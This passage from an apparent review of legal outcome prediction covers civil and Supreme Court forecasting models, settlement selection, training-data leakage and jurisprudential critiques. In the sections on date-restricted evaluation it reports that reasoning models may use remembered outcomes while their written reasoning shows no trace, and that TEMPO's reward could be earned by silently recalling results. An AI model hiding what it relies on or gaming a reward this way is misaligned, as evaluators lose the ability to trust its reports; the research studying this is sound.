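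Tippett and colleagues used the briefs from 444 federal employment cases in which a party asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Sentence length did not help predict the outcomes, and emphatic words such as "clearly" helped a little. Their best model linked briefs that cited the same precedents and estimated each brief's chance of success from the outcomes of the briefs linked to it. Medvedeva and McBride report an MCC of 0.48 for the study, where guessing would score 0. Tippett and colleagues conclude that good lawyering may come down to good legal research. The model may instead have worked because briefs with the same citations come from the same sort of dispute, and some sorts of dispute usually end one way.

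The Groningen website JURI SAYS came closest to a running forecast. Each month it trained a word-count classifier on everything except the newest month's decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, then predicted those decisions from the communicated cases. Medvedeva and colleagues reported 75% accuracy. The University of Groningen's *Computer predicts court decisions* (2020) gave 73% for the previous year. When Medvedeva and colleagues compared early and late documents in 2021, the same type of classifier scored 65% to 68% on the early ones. That classifier beat the majority baseline by about nine percentage points at most, so the website's margin was probably modest too.

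The research project COHUBICOL found that the site's accuracy varied a lot from month to month and that the site showed each prediction only after the court had published its judgment. The input predated the decision, as a real forecast requires, but visitors could not check that the prediction was also made before the decision.

### A forecast at every filing

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* covers ordinary disputes, such as those over injuries, contracts, jobs and property. It uses a random sample of 102,721 cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 US states. It treats each document in a case as a point at which someone might want a forecast, so a case with ten documents gets ten forecasts. Each forecast gives the probability of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement.

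Three restrictions keep later information out:

- The model receives nothing filed on or after the date of the document that ended the case.
- Comparisons with earlier cases, and the track records of judges and law firms, use only cases that ended before the current one began.
- The training set contains the 80% of cases that began earliest, and the test set contains the 20% that began latest.

The split can let the model learn from a few results that were not yet known when a test case was filed, because a long training case may have ended after that date. The effect is probably small.

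To build the inputs, the team had a language model write a short summary of each document and answer fixed questions about it, covering details such as the area of law, the kinds of party and the status of any motions. Decision trees then turned 98 features into the three probabilities.

The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61% of about 143,000 test documents. Always answering "settlement", the most common outcome in the test set, would be correct for 45%. A version with only basic features, such as the court, the parties, the type of dispute and the state of the motions, reached 58%. The content of the filings, comparisons with earlier cases and records of judges and law firms together added three points.

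The basic features deliberately include the judge's earlier rulings on motions to dismiss and for summary judgment, which a litigant would also have. Another feature records whether a document describes a settlement as pending. A forecast made after these events partly reflects what the judge or the parties have already done. The 61% pools forecasts from all stages, so it is not the accuracy a plaintiff could expect on the day of filing.

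The model was far more accurate when it assigned a high probability to an outcome. Its predictions with a probability above 90% were right 97% of the time for plaintiff wins and 95% of the time for plaintiff losses, but only about one document in twenty received such a prediction. For probabilities in the middle of the range, it was right about half the time.

### Similar cases and how they ended

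The five features that influenced the forecasts most all record how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases. The system represents everything filed in a case so far as a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. It then finds the 10, 50 or 1,000 resolved cases with the most similar lists and calculates the share that plaintiffs won. If the drain-case manager had sued in one of these states and plaintiffs had won 30 of the 50 most similar cases, the feature would be 0.6.

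The team likens this to the way lawyers judge a new case by comparing it with earlier ones. The resemblance is loose, because a lawyer looks for a case that shares the facts on which the legal rule depends, whereas the distance between two lists of numbers reflects the overall content of the cases. Two disputes about managers who swore and walked out could be close together by this measure even if only one employer had proved a fair reason for the dismissal, a difference that could decide both cases.

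Some of what the model learned also seems to be specific to particular states. When the team trained it on some states and tested it on others, accuracy fell to 54%, although the mix of outcomes may also have differed between the two groups.

### Why longer records did not sharpen the forecasts

To measure how uncertain each forecast was, the team used its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. A forecast of 70% loss, 20% settlement and 10% win has an entropy of 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. A forecast that is certain of one outcome scores 0, and one that gives all three outcomes equal chances scores 1.10, the maximum.

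Average entropy rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to about 0.88 for the latest, although the parties' answers and the judge's rulings on motions might be expected to lower it. It rose mainly because easy cases end sooner. For example, if one case has an entropy of 0.5 and ends after two filings, while another has an entropy of 1.0 and goes on for ten, the average is 0.75 at the first filing and 1.0 at the fifth, though neither forecast has changed. When the team compared cases of the same final length, the average stayed between 0.82 and 0.84.

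It still did not fall, and the data cannot show why. The law may leave some disputes open, or the decisive information may never enter the public record. In the drain case, the firm offered no oral evidence at the hearing, and a forecaster could not have learned this from any earlier filing. The method may also be partly responsible. It blends each new document into a single representation of the whole record, so one important late affidavit may barely change the model's input.

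The extra features helped most in fairly clear cases, where they raised accuracy by up to nine points, and did not help in the most uncertain group. This is partly due to how the team sorted the documents. A case counted as clear when the model with all the features made a high-confidence prediction, and those predictions were usually right.

### The Supreme Court's 2024 term

Stiglitz's own model uses documents instead of variables coded by experts. For each case he collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. Language models extracted features from these texts, such as the legal stakes and how often each justice had questioned each side. He then fine-tuned the openly available language model Llama 3.1 on the 2010 to 2023 terms to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse the lower court. A simulation that allows for correlated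 votes among the justices turned the nine probabilities into a forecast for the case.

He tested it on the 2024 term. The model could not use anything that appeared after the oral argument, including press commentary and the date of the decision. He also reran the older methods on the same term.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| The 2002 contest's method | 68% | 72% |
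| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's method | 68% | 75% |
| The same, with only what was known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's model with oral argument | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd | 81% | 76% |

The human crowd is made up of people who enter predictions on a website. Stiglitz's model predicted case outcomes better than they did, but not votes. Unlike the model, they could read commentary and wait until just before the decision to predict.

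The test included only 56 cases from the term, so 82% accuracy means 46 correct predictions, compared with 41 for always predicting "reverse" and about 43 for the crowd. With so few cases, the accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points. Stiglitz acknowledges the small sample and was publishing live predictions for the following term as a further test.

The model correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only 7 of the 15 affirmances, including just one of the six unanimous affirmances. Stiglitz suggests that it defaults to predicting reversal when a case gives only a weak signal.

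Without the oral argument, accuracy on case outcomes was slightly below the baseline. Adding the argument raised accuracy by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. The justices have read the briefs by then, and their questions can reveal how they lean. A forecast that uses the argument still comes before the decision, but it draws on the justices' reactions, which someone deciding whether to appeal does not have.

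The stated probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Stiglitz reports a Brier score of 0.17 for votes, which is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, so lower is better. He compares it with the 0.35 scored by always predicting a reversal with certainty. A tougher baseline, giving every vote the term's overall 65% chance of being a vote to reverse, would score about 0.23, still worse than the model.

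The court usually releases its most controversial decisions in June, at the end of its term. The model predicted these best, getting 90% of the outcomes right, compared with 67% for March to May. Stiglitz attributes this to the many June cases that divide the justices along familiar ideological lines. The model got 86% of the votes right in cases decided 6–3, compared with 75% in unanimous ones.

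### Disputes that never reach a judgment

Collections of judgments leave out the disputes that settled, and the settled disputes are not a random sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties go to trial when their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by enough to outweigh what they would save by settling, which happens most often in close cases. If they were right, most judgments would come from hard disputes, and a prediction model's accuracy on them would understate how predictable disputes are in general.

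Stiglitz found some support for this in the Supreme Court. Few of his model's forecasts were close to certain, and the average probability of reversal was 65%. The average is probably above 50% because of another layer of selection, in which the justices choose their own cases and tend to take those they think the lower court got wrong. The 65% describes only cases the court accepted, so a litigant who is still deciding whether to ask for a hearing cannot rely on it.

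In the civil records, by contrast, only about a quarter of the documents with the least uncertain forecasts came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third of those with the highest. The team suggests that a defendant who is sure to lose may not respond, and that a judge may quickly dismiss a hopeless claim. Part of the pattern comes from using entropy to measure uncertainty, since nearly certain forecasts were usually of a win or a loss rather than a settlement.

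Case selection affects a model's score, which will be higher on a dataset full of uncontested cases than on one that leaves them out. Xie and colleagues probably removed some of the easiest cases when they dropped the one-page tribunal decisions. Medvedeva and McBride raise a similar concern about models that predict appeals from lower-court decisions, because many losing parties never appeal.

Cases that settle are missing from the judgments, which matters to someone with a new dispute even if the model's score is accurate. Suppose that 60 of 100 workers settle and 16 of the other 40 win. A model trained on the judgments would put the average chance of winning at 40%, although most of the workers will never get a judgment. If those who settled had stronger claims, 40% would also underestimate the strength of a typical claim.

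Including settlements does not fully solve the problem, because many leave little trace in the court file. The 2026 civil study counts a case as a plaintiff loss when the parties settle privately and the file shows only a dismissal. It recorded settlements in 34% of cases, while an earlier study estimated a settlement rate of about two thirds in two federal districts. The model may therefore have confidently predicted a loss, and been scored as correct, in some cases where the plaintiff was paid.

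### Where the signal comes from

The two 2026 studies show that a model using only material that predates the decision can forecast outcomes better than the majority baseline, and that its probabilities can be informative. In ordinary civil cases, the advantage is considerable on average and large for a small minority of filings. For the Supreme Court, the evidence covers one term, and the gain on case outcomes depends on having the justices' remarks from oral argument.

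A model can make these forecasts without applying a legal rule. It can get a case right because plaintiffs usually won similar cases, or because that type of dispute tends to settle. Semo and colleagues found that one of their models, when predicting the outcome of an overtime case, relied most on the word "flsa", the abbreviation of the Fair Labor Standards Act. They also found that some areas of law correlate strongly with one outcome. The abbreviation identifies the kind of claim, which may be enough for a fair guess without assessing whether the employer underpaid the worker.

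Voting patterns can also make Supreme Court decisions predictable. Stiglitz argues that rules are more likely to be able to guide people's conduct in predictable areas of law. But he attributes the predictability of the June cases largely to ideology, which complicates that view. A citizen could use the justices' ideology to guess the result without learning much about what the law requires.

In *Thompson v. United States*, the court had to decide whether a law against false statements to a federal bank regulator also covers statements that are misleading but not false. The model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, but both voted to reverse it. Stiglitz thinks the model probably made this prediction because the two justices are generally sceptical of criminal defendants. He suggests that their commitment to the exact words of the statute may have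 outweighed that tendency.

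## Language models and cases they may have seen

Stiglitz gave his model only documents from before each Supreme Court ruling, and he built it on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, before the term he tested began. A model from 2026 given the same documents might not have been forecasting, because it could have learned the results in its original training, from the judgments, press reports or later opinions that cite them. With web search, it could also have looked them up.

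This kind of outcome leakage doesn't come from the case text, so deleting revealing phrases or replacing the facts section with an earlier document doesn't reduce it.

### Why dates alone do not solve the problem

A chronological split keeps a word-count classifier from learning test outcomes in advance, because the classifier has no information except what is in its training set. If researchers train it on judgments up to 2018, it contains nothing about 2019. A language model has already been trained on other text, which may include the test cases. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested two language models on US court cases from 2015 to July 2024 and excluded those cases from its own training data. But the models' knowledge cutoffs were about March 2025 and February 2026, so their developers could have trained them on the result of every test case. Zhang and Stadie chose such cases deliberately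 to study this problem.

Testing only on cases decided after a model's training cutoff avoids this problem if the cutoff is reliable and the model cannot search, but cutoffs are often approximate. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives one DeepSeek model's cutoff as December 2024 in a table and January 2025 in the discussion. A one-month difference can matter when a court rules on several cases a week.

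Unseen cases also become scarce, because each new model tends to have a later cutoff than the last. The strongest models therefore have the fewest usable cases, and a fair comparison of several models needs cases later than all their cutoffs. Raina and colleagues limited their European study to 30 cases published from April 2025 onwards, because early trials had shown that models memorise cases, especially much-discussed ones. The model they tested, GPT-5.4, had a cutoff of 31 August 2025, so some of the cases could still have been in its training data.

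### What models remember

The most direct evidence comes from Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which used CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice dataset built from US court opinions. Each item is a passage that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (the point of law on which the court decided it) blanked out. The model has to choose the right holding from five options, so guessing would score 20%. On 406 of the items, Demir also tested a version with fictitious names and citations, and one that showed the model only the citation.

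| Model | Full passage | Fictitious names and citations | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| pplx-decider | 90.1% | 89.4% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6% | 76.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 67.5% | 34.7% |

Gemini picked the right holding 74% of the time when given little more than a case's volume and page number. The citation also gives the court and year, which may have helped it rule out some options, but a model that had never seen these cases could hardly reach that accuracy.

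Disguising the case lowered the scores of the ten models Demir tested by 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they could usually answer from the passage without remembering the case. Memory is therefore less of a concern for CaseHOLD, where the passage usually contains enough to find the answer, than for forecasting, where a claim form or a brief leaves much more open and a remembered result would help more. Demir also tested holdings rather than outcomes, though anyone who knows that a court held a search unlawful can often work out who won.

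CaseHOLD contains only cases that a later court thought worth citing, so many of them probably appear repeatedly in the models' training data. An ordinary employment dispute may appear only as a single judgment on a government website. In the tribunal study by Watson and colleagues, DeepSeek was given summaries of published judgments from 2023 or earlier. Without solved examples, it did worse than the law students. If it had memorised the outcomes, it should have done far better. Memorisation is probably a much bigger problem for famous cases than for disputes like the drain case.

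Another kind of test checks whether a model has seen a dataset's own text. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) applies one to SARA, a set of tax-law problems. The model must pick the option that matches the dataset from several choices. Models often favour certain positions in a list regardless of content, so the test puts the right answer in positions the model normally avoids. A model that still picks it more often than chance has probably seen the text before. The test doesn't show whether the model's memory of the text affects its answers, but Demir checks this with disguised passages.

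### Telling a model to forget

A researcher testing a new model on old cases might instruct it to use no information from after a certain date. Li and colleagues tested this approach with nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments, which were not chosen for their legal content. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before all nine models' knowledge cutoffs and the rest after all of them. If the models could comply, they would forecast both groups about equally well.

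The models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have learned. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where the events had received far more coverage. A Supreme Court ruling on presidential power is likely to resemble the political questions more.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's training cutoff and mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136, where lower is better. On questions later than both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, with 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek therefore had an advantage only on questions whose answers could have been in its training data.

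Checking the models' written reasoning for later information would not have revealed their use of it. When Li and colleagues asked models to reason step by step under the date limit, 98.8% of the explanations from models specially trained to reason contained no later information. Yet these models had a larger gap between the two groups of questions than the others did, 0.097 against 0.067.

### Two attempts to enforce a date

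Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, audit the explanations more closely. Their method breaks an explanation into single claims and searches for the earliest date at which the public could have known each one. It then estimates how much each claim moved the prediction, by hiding different combinations of claims and having the model predict again. If claim $i$ has influence $\phi_i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 when the claim comes from after the permitted date and 0 otherwise, the leakage rate is

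$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

Suppose an explanation rests on three claims with influences of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the first is too recent. Only one of the three claims has leaked, but the leakage rate is 60%, because that claim accounts for 0.30 of the total influence of 0.50.

They used this measure to test search engines with a date filter. The 827 forecasting questions resolved after all three models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. When the models could search, the leakage rate was still 17% to 19%. The filter is supposed to exclude later pages, but it can miss later material because some pages carry the wrong publication date and editors add new material to old pages.

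Their remedy, TimeSPEC, checks every claim in a draft prediction, searches again to replace any that are too recent, and bases the final answer on the claims that pass. They tested it on 100 recent Supreme Court cases, with the cutoff date for information set between the oral argument and the ruling. The model, Qwen3.5-35B, estimated the probability that the petitioner, the party asking the Court to overturn the lower court's decision, would win. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.75.

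| Method | Leakage rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 11.7% | 0.815 |
| Instruction plus date-filtered search | 32.5% | 0.835 |
| TimeSPEC | 5.9% | 0.818 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that later knowledge adds little to predictions in law, because precedent, statutes and earlier opinions already provide enough information. The same audit sharply lowered scores for ranking shares during the 2020 market crash, when earlier information was of little use.

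Remembered outcomes could also explain the small differences between the legal scores. The audit covers only what the model writes, so if Qwen3.5 remembered a result and supported its prediction with old precedents, the explanation would pass and the score would barely change. The final step of TimeSPEC doesn't rule this out, since the model that combines the approved claims may also remember the result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks such knowledge without removing it.

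TEMPO trains the model to avoid evidence from after the permitted date. For each practice case, the model writes several answers, each with a list of dated evidence, an explanation and a prediction. If any answer in the group uses later evidence, the training rewards every answer in the group only for avoiding such evidence. An answer with $n$ claims that use later evidence gets a reward of $e^{-0.5n}$, which is 1 for no such claims, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. If no answer in the group uses later evidence, the reward depends on the accuracy of the predictions, adjusted for how well the answers use their evidence.

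For the legal task, Zhang and Stadie trained on 894 Supreme Court and federal appeal cases and tested on 100 others. They also gave the untrained models 90 control cases decided after February 2026, later than both models' cutoffs. In the next table, "Leaked" is the share of claims that are too recent, not weighted by influence.

| Method | Qwen3-30B: leaked | Qwen3-30B: score | Qwen3.5-35B: leaked | Qwen3.5-35B: score |
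|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 2.2% | 0.757 | 2.1% | 0.675 |
| Date-filtered search | 3.2% | 0.875 | 4.0% | 0.890 |
| TimeSPEC | 0.1% | 0.824 | 0.8% | 0.811 |
| TEMPO | 0.7% | 0.804 | 0.6% | 0.741 |
| Instruction only, control cases | 0.0% | 0.707 | 0.0% | 0.647 |

TEMPO reduces visible leakage and predicts better than an instruction alone. Zhang and Stadie take its lead over the control row to confirm genuine prediction from valid evidence. But that comparison changes both the training and the cases, since the trained models answered cases whose results they might remember, while the untrained models answered cases they could not know. Separating the two effects would require running the trained models on the 90 control cases.

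Once the visible leaks stop, TEMPO rewards correct answers on cases whose results the model may already have learned. A model could therefore earn the full reward by recalling the result without saying so and citing only old evidence for it. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning has taught reasoning models to do something similar. TEMPO's results don't show whether this happened.

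In the control row, which covers cases the models could not have known, both models scored below 0.75, so a program that always answered 50% would have done better. The lower scores may partly reflect harder cases, and with about 100 cases in each group, the gap of 0.03 to 0.05 between the first and last rows could be chance. Scores also vary a great deal with the cases and the prompt. For example, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.815 in the earlier study with the same kind of instruction.

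### Four models and the 2025 term

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case that the Supreme Court heard in full in its 2025 term. This is a cleaner test because the models' original training could not have included the term's rulings. The term began on 6 October 2025, and the developers had released all four models by then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only a week earlier. Li and colleagues list January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro and September 2024 for GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5.

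The article is dated 10 July 2026, after the rulings, so a model with web access could also have looked up any that the court had already published. The predictions count as forecasts only if the models had no web access or answered before the court ruled.

In their abstract, Stillwell and Harrington report that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly accurately, but that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices' votes came from the court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case. A model that has learned which justices usually vote together can get many votes right without using the briefs. The relevant baseline is therefore a program that predicts votes only from each justice's usual leanings, which is harder to beat than always predicting "reverse".

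*How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) builds baselines of this kind for the same term, using the justices' ideology scores, their questions at oral argument, and the rule of always picking the petitioner. It covers 56 signed decisions and 495 votes. Petitioners have historically won at least 66% of cases, so always picking them would be expected to get about 37 of the 56 right.

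Stillwell and Harrington also found that the models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the court settled on narrow, often technical grounds. If a model predicts a 6–3 win for the conservative side and the court rules 9–0 for that side on a procedural point, the model gets the winner and six of the nine votes right. It still scores fairly well, but it has misjudged the basis for the decision. If the court instead rules 9–0 for the other side, the model gets the winner wrong and only three votes right.

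Ideology helps predict the outcome when the court decides the political question, as in the June cases that Stiglitz's model predicted best, but it is a poor guide when the court avoids that question. Predicting which will happen requires some attention to legal issues, such as whether the party had the right to sue.

### Forecasts on record before the ruling

A forecast published before the ruling avoids most of these difficulties, because the judgment cannot yet appear in training data or search results. Anyone can also check the forecast's date.

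The Economist has done this with SCOTUSbot, its system for asking language models about Supreme Court cases. After trying it on headline cases from the previous term, the magazine expanded the exercise with the forecasting website Good Judgment Open. The *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with the models on several of the new term's most important cases, and was due to close on 1 July 2026.

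The bot predicted that President Trump would lose 8–1 in the case on his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, according to The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*. *How did Trump do in the most recent U.S. Supreme Court term?* (Schramm, 2026) reports that he did lose. Feldman adds that Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion and that justices from both ideological blocs supported the result. But the direction was easy to guess. Feldman notes that a Washington Post analysis published before the argument had already rated the administration's chances as extremely low.

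The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a harder test, on *Chatrie v. United States*. The article came out on 17 June, while the case was pending. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's location records of phones near the bank, and Okello Chatrie argued that this violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Of the 15 appeal judges, 14 had voted to uphold the decision to admit the evidence. Three commercial legal systems, CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé, were each given the same prompt once, along with the same briefs, court records and transcript of the oral argument.

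All three systems predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. They differed only on the votes of Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett. But the Associated Press had reported after the argument that the court seemed inclined to allow such warrants.

According to Feldman, the court then held 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search. This fits the direction of the three predictions, but the vote counts aren't directly comparable. The systems predicted votes to reverse, and a justice could agree that there had been a search and still find the warrant reasonable. The trial judge had admitted the evidence because the officer relied on the warrant in good faith, although the warrant was probably unconstitutional. The ruling that there was a search therefore does not by itself settle whether Chatrie's conviction stands.

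Even a clear success in one case would have been weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be one that predicts 80% of cases correctly or one that always picks the petitioner and is right 66% of the time. One correct prediction raises the probability that it is the 80% system from 50% to only 55%. It takes about 46 cases, most of a term, for the difference between 66% and 80% to reach twice the standard error. Three systems that agree on one case do not provide three independent pieces of evidence, because they had the same documents and prompt and may run on related models. The National Law Review likewise calls its experiment a practical demonstration, not a scientific study.

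The models in the 2025-term study are also more than a year old. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind them. Those questions are mostly about politics, economics and world events, and skill at them may or may not carry over to courts. Most rulings in the Supreme Court term that opened in October 2026 are still to come, so models released by this autumn can be tested on several dozen cases whose outcomes cannot have been in their training data.

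## Whether correct outcomes show legal reasoning

A model released this autumn might correctly predict most of the Supreme Court's decisions in its new term. Whether that would show that it understands the law depends partly on what law is, a question lawyers were debating long before such models existed.

In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, the Massachusetts judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as prophecies of what the courts will in fact do. He asked his audience to view the law as a "bad man" would, who cares nothing for morality and only wants to know what a court will do to him. A reliable forecast gives this man and his lawyer everything they want from the law. If Holmes was right, forecasting court decisions well enough would amount to knowing the law, whatever method produced the forecasts.

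The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this account leaves out the judge. A judge cannot work out what the law requires of her by predicting her own decision. She treats the rule as a reason for her decision, and afterwards as the justification she owes the losing side. In the drain case, the judge allowed the unfair dismissal claim because the law requires an employer to prove a fair reason, and a forecast of the ruling could not have replaced that reason. Hart imagined an observer who learns from watching a traffic signal that cars usually stop when the light turns red. The observer can predict the traffic without realising that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

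Holmes was describing what a client needs and Hart what a judge does, so their views conflict less than they seem to. An accurate forecaster could serve Holmes's client well while still, like Hart's observer, predicting decisions without treating legal rules as reasons for them.

### What a bare outcome leaves out

In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) asked what a judge deciding a case could learn from a program that predicts outcomes. Suppose the claimant won 80% of the test cases in which the program predicted a win for the claimant. Applying that figure to future cases requires three assumptions: judges will keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases will stay the same, and the program got its test cases right for the right reasons.

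Even then, the 80% describes a group of cases, and the judge knows much more than the program's prediction about the case in front of her. Bex and Prakken compare this to an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones. You can reasonably expect a red ball from the top until you learn that someone put in all the red balls first, then the blue ones, and never shook the urn. In the drain case, the judge knew that the firm had put forward no fair reason, so the success rate of similar claims no longer mattered.

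A program that predicts court decisions is scored against what judges decide, so correctly predicting an unlawful decision still counts as a success. As Bex and Prakken put it, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision". A doctor has good reason to consult a program that recognises skin cancer better than she does, because examining the tissue under a microscope can show which of them was right. Courts have no such independent test. If every judge obeyed the same program, its accuracy would rise to 100% without any decision becoming better justified.

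They limit their conclusion to judges deciding individual cases and accept that predictors may have other uses. A worker wondering whether to sue knows her own story but usually has little idea how tribunals treat similar cases, so she could learn something from a success rate. Their argument also concerns what a bare prediction tells its user. A system could reason well internally and still not help the judge if it output only the word "win".

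Bench-Capon, in *Legal Cases*, says that a classifier sorts past decisions, but a court deciding a new case may create a rule that constrains later ones. Machine learning needs many ordinary cases, while case law develops through a few hard ones. HYPO, a well-known early program for reasoning with legal precedents, used fewer than 30 cases. Bench-Capon also says that researchers report 80% accuracy as a success, but a court could not accept deciding 20% of its cases wrongly.

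The point about creating rules applies mainly to higher courts; the tribunal in the drain case applied settled rules and made no new ones. The point about the 20% also needs qualifying, because a prediction that differs from the court's decision counts as an error, and sometimes the court got the law wrong.

### The argument from sustained accuracy

There is a good argument that correct predictions can be evidence of legal reasoning. Courts decide many cases by applying law to facts, so a model that predicts their decisions across many years, courts and kinds of claim must be tracking what those decisions depend on. Shortcuts tend to stop working when a drafting formula changes or a new kind of dispute arises. Law teachers rely on similar reasoning when they grade exams. They cannot observe a student's thinking, so they infer it from answers to varied questions.

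Accuracy can therefore be evidence of legal knowledge, and how strong it is depends on how well a model without that knowledge would have done. Let $L$ be the hypothesis that the model has captured the legal rule, $S$ the hypothesis that it uses a shortcut, and $s$ its score. Then

$$\frac{P(L\mid s)}{P(S\mid s)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(s\mid L)}{P(s\mid S)}.$$

Suppose a model that has captured the rule gets each case right with probability 80%, and a model that only knows which kind of party usually wins does so with probability 78%. A score of 80 out of 100 is then only about 1.1 times as likely from the first model as from the second, so it is almost no evidence that a model has captured the rule. If the shortcut works only 55% of the time in another court, while the rule still works 80% of the time, the same score there is nearly a million times as likely from the first model.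 Correct outcomes on new cases are therefore poor evidence of legal reasoning when the shortcut works as well on those cases as on the old ones. Supreme Court voting blocs are such a shortcut, because they persist from one term to the next.

Few systems have sustained the accuracy that this argument requires. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, checked the public record of the forecasting website JURI SAYS. Its developers had reported 75% accuracy, but by July 2022 its average since launch was 59.1%. Its monthly accuracy was 87.2% in January 2021 and 48.9% that November. Collenette and colleagues attribute this drop to using old cases to predict new ones while the law changes. The law rarely changes enough in ten months to explain so large a drop, so the mix of cases probably matters too.

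### Accurate networks that missed the rules

A model may also have learned only part of the law, and the test cases may not require the rest. Nobody can easily check this with real judgments, because lawyers disagree about what the full set of rules is. In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon avoided the problem by inventing a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

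- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men);
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- be married to the patient;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live less than 50 miles away if the patient was staying in hospital, or at least 50 miles away if the patient was only visiting it for treatment.

One study generated artificial applicants, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones, and trained small neural networks on 2,400 of them. The networks classified about 99% of new applicants correctly, but they had failed to learn two of the six eligibility conditions, those on age and distance.

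This was possible because ineligible applicants failed about four conditions on average. A network that did not use age could usually still reject a 40-year-old because the applicant also failed another condition. A program that checked only the right four conditions would classify 98.95% of the applicants correctly. Bench-Capon therefore made a set of "near misses", in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. The same networks classified 72% to 77% of these correctly.

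Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and also tried training on 50,000 cases. They added two tests that each isolate one rule. In the age test, every applicant meets the other five conditions, so only age and sex decide the answer. The table gives the accuracy of their simplest network, averaged over 50 runs.

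| Training cases | Ordinary applicants | Near misses | Age rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 near misses | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 near misses | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The network in the first row was 99% accurate on ordinary applicants, but on the age rule it scored below the 57.5% that a program would get by rejecting every applicant. Training on twenty times as much ordinary data helped only a little. Training on near misses helped much more, because a network cannot classify them correctly without using every condition. The last row also supports the argument from accuracy, since the network that scored 98.5% on near misses had learned both rules.

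Steging and colleagues then tested networks on a real rule, the duty in Dutch law to compensate someone for a wrongful act. They reduced it to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 possible cases, and trained the networks on a sample containing about 35% of them. Accuracy on new cases was again 98% to 99%. The rule requires that the act be attributable to the person, which any of three grounds can establish. In 128 cases this condition alone decides the outcome, and it fails in the 16 where all three grounds are missing. Always answering "must pay" would score 87.5% on those 128 cases, and the networks scored 91% to 94%.

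Steging and colleagues report that the networks gave the wrong answer in 87.5% of the cases that failed this condition. The accuracy figures imply a lower error rate, between about half and three quarters. At either rate, the networks would make many people pay who should not, and these errors barely affect the overall score.

These experiments show that a network can be highly accurate without learning every rule, but not how often this happens with real judgments. Collenette and colleagues note that parties usually litigate over one disputed point, so many decided cases resemble near misses. Datasets that include hopeless claims, however, contain many cases that fail for several reasons. The networks also received every fact as a number or a yes or no, whereas a model that reads a judgment has to find the facts first.

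### Reasons on paper

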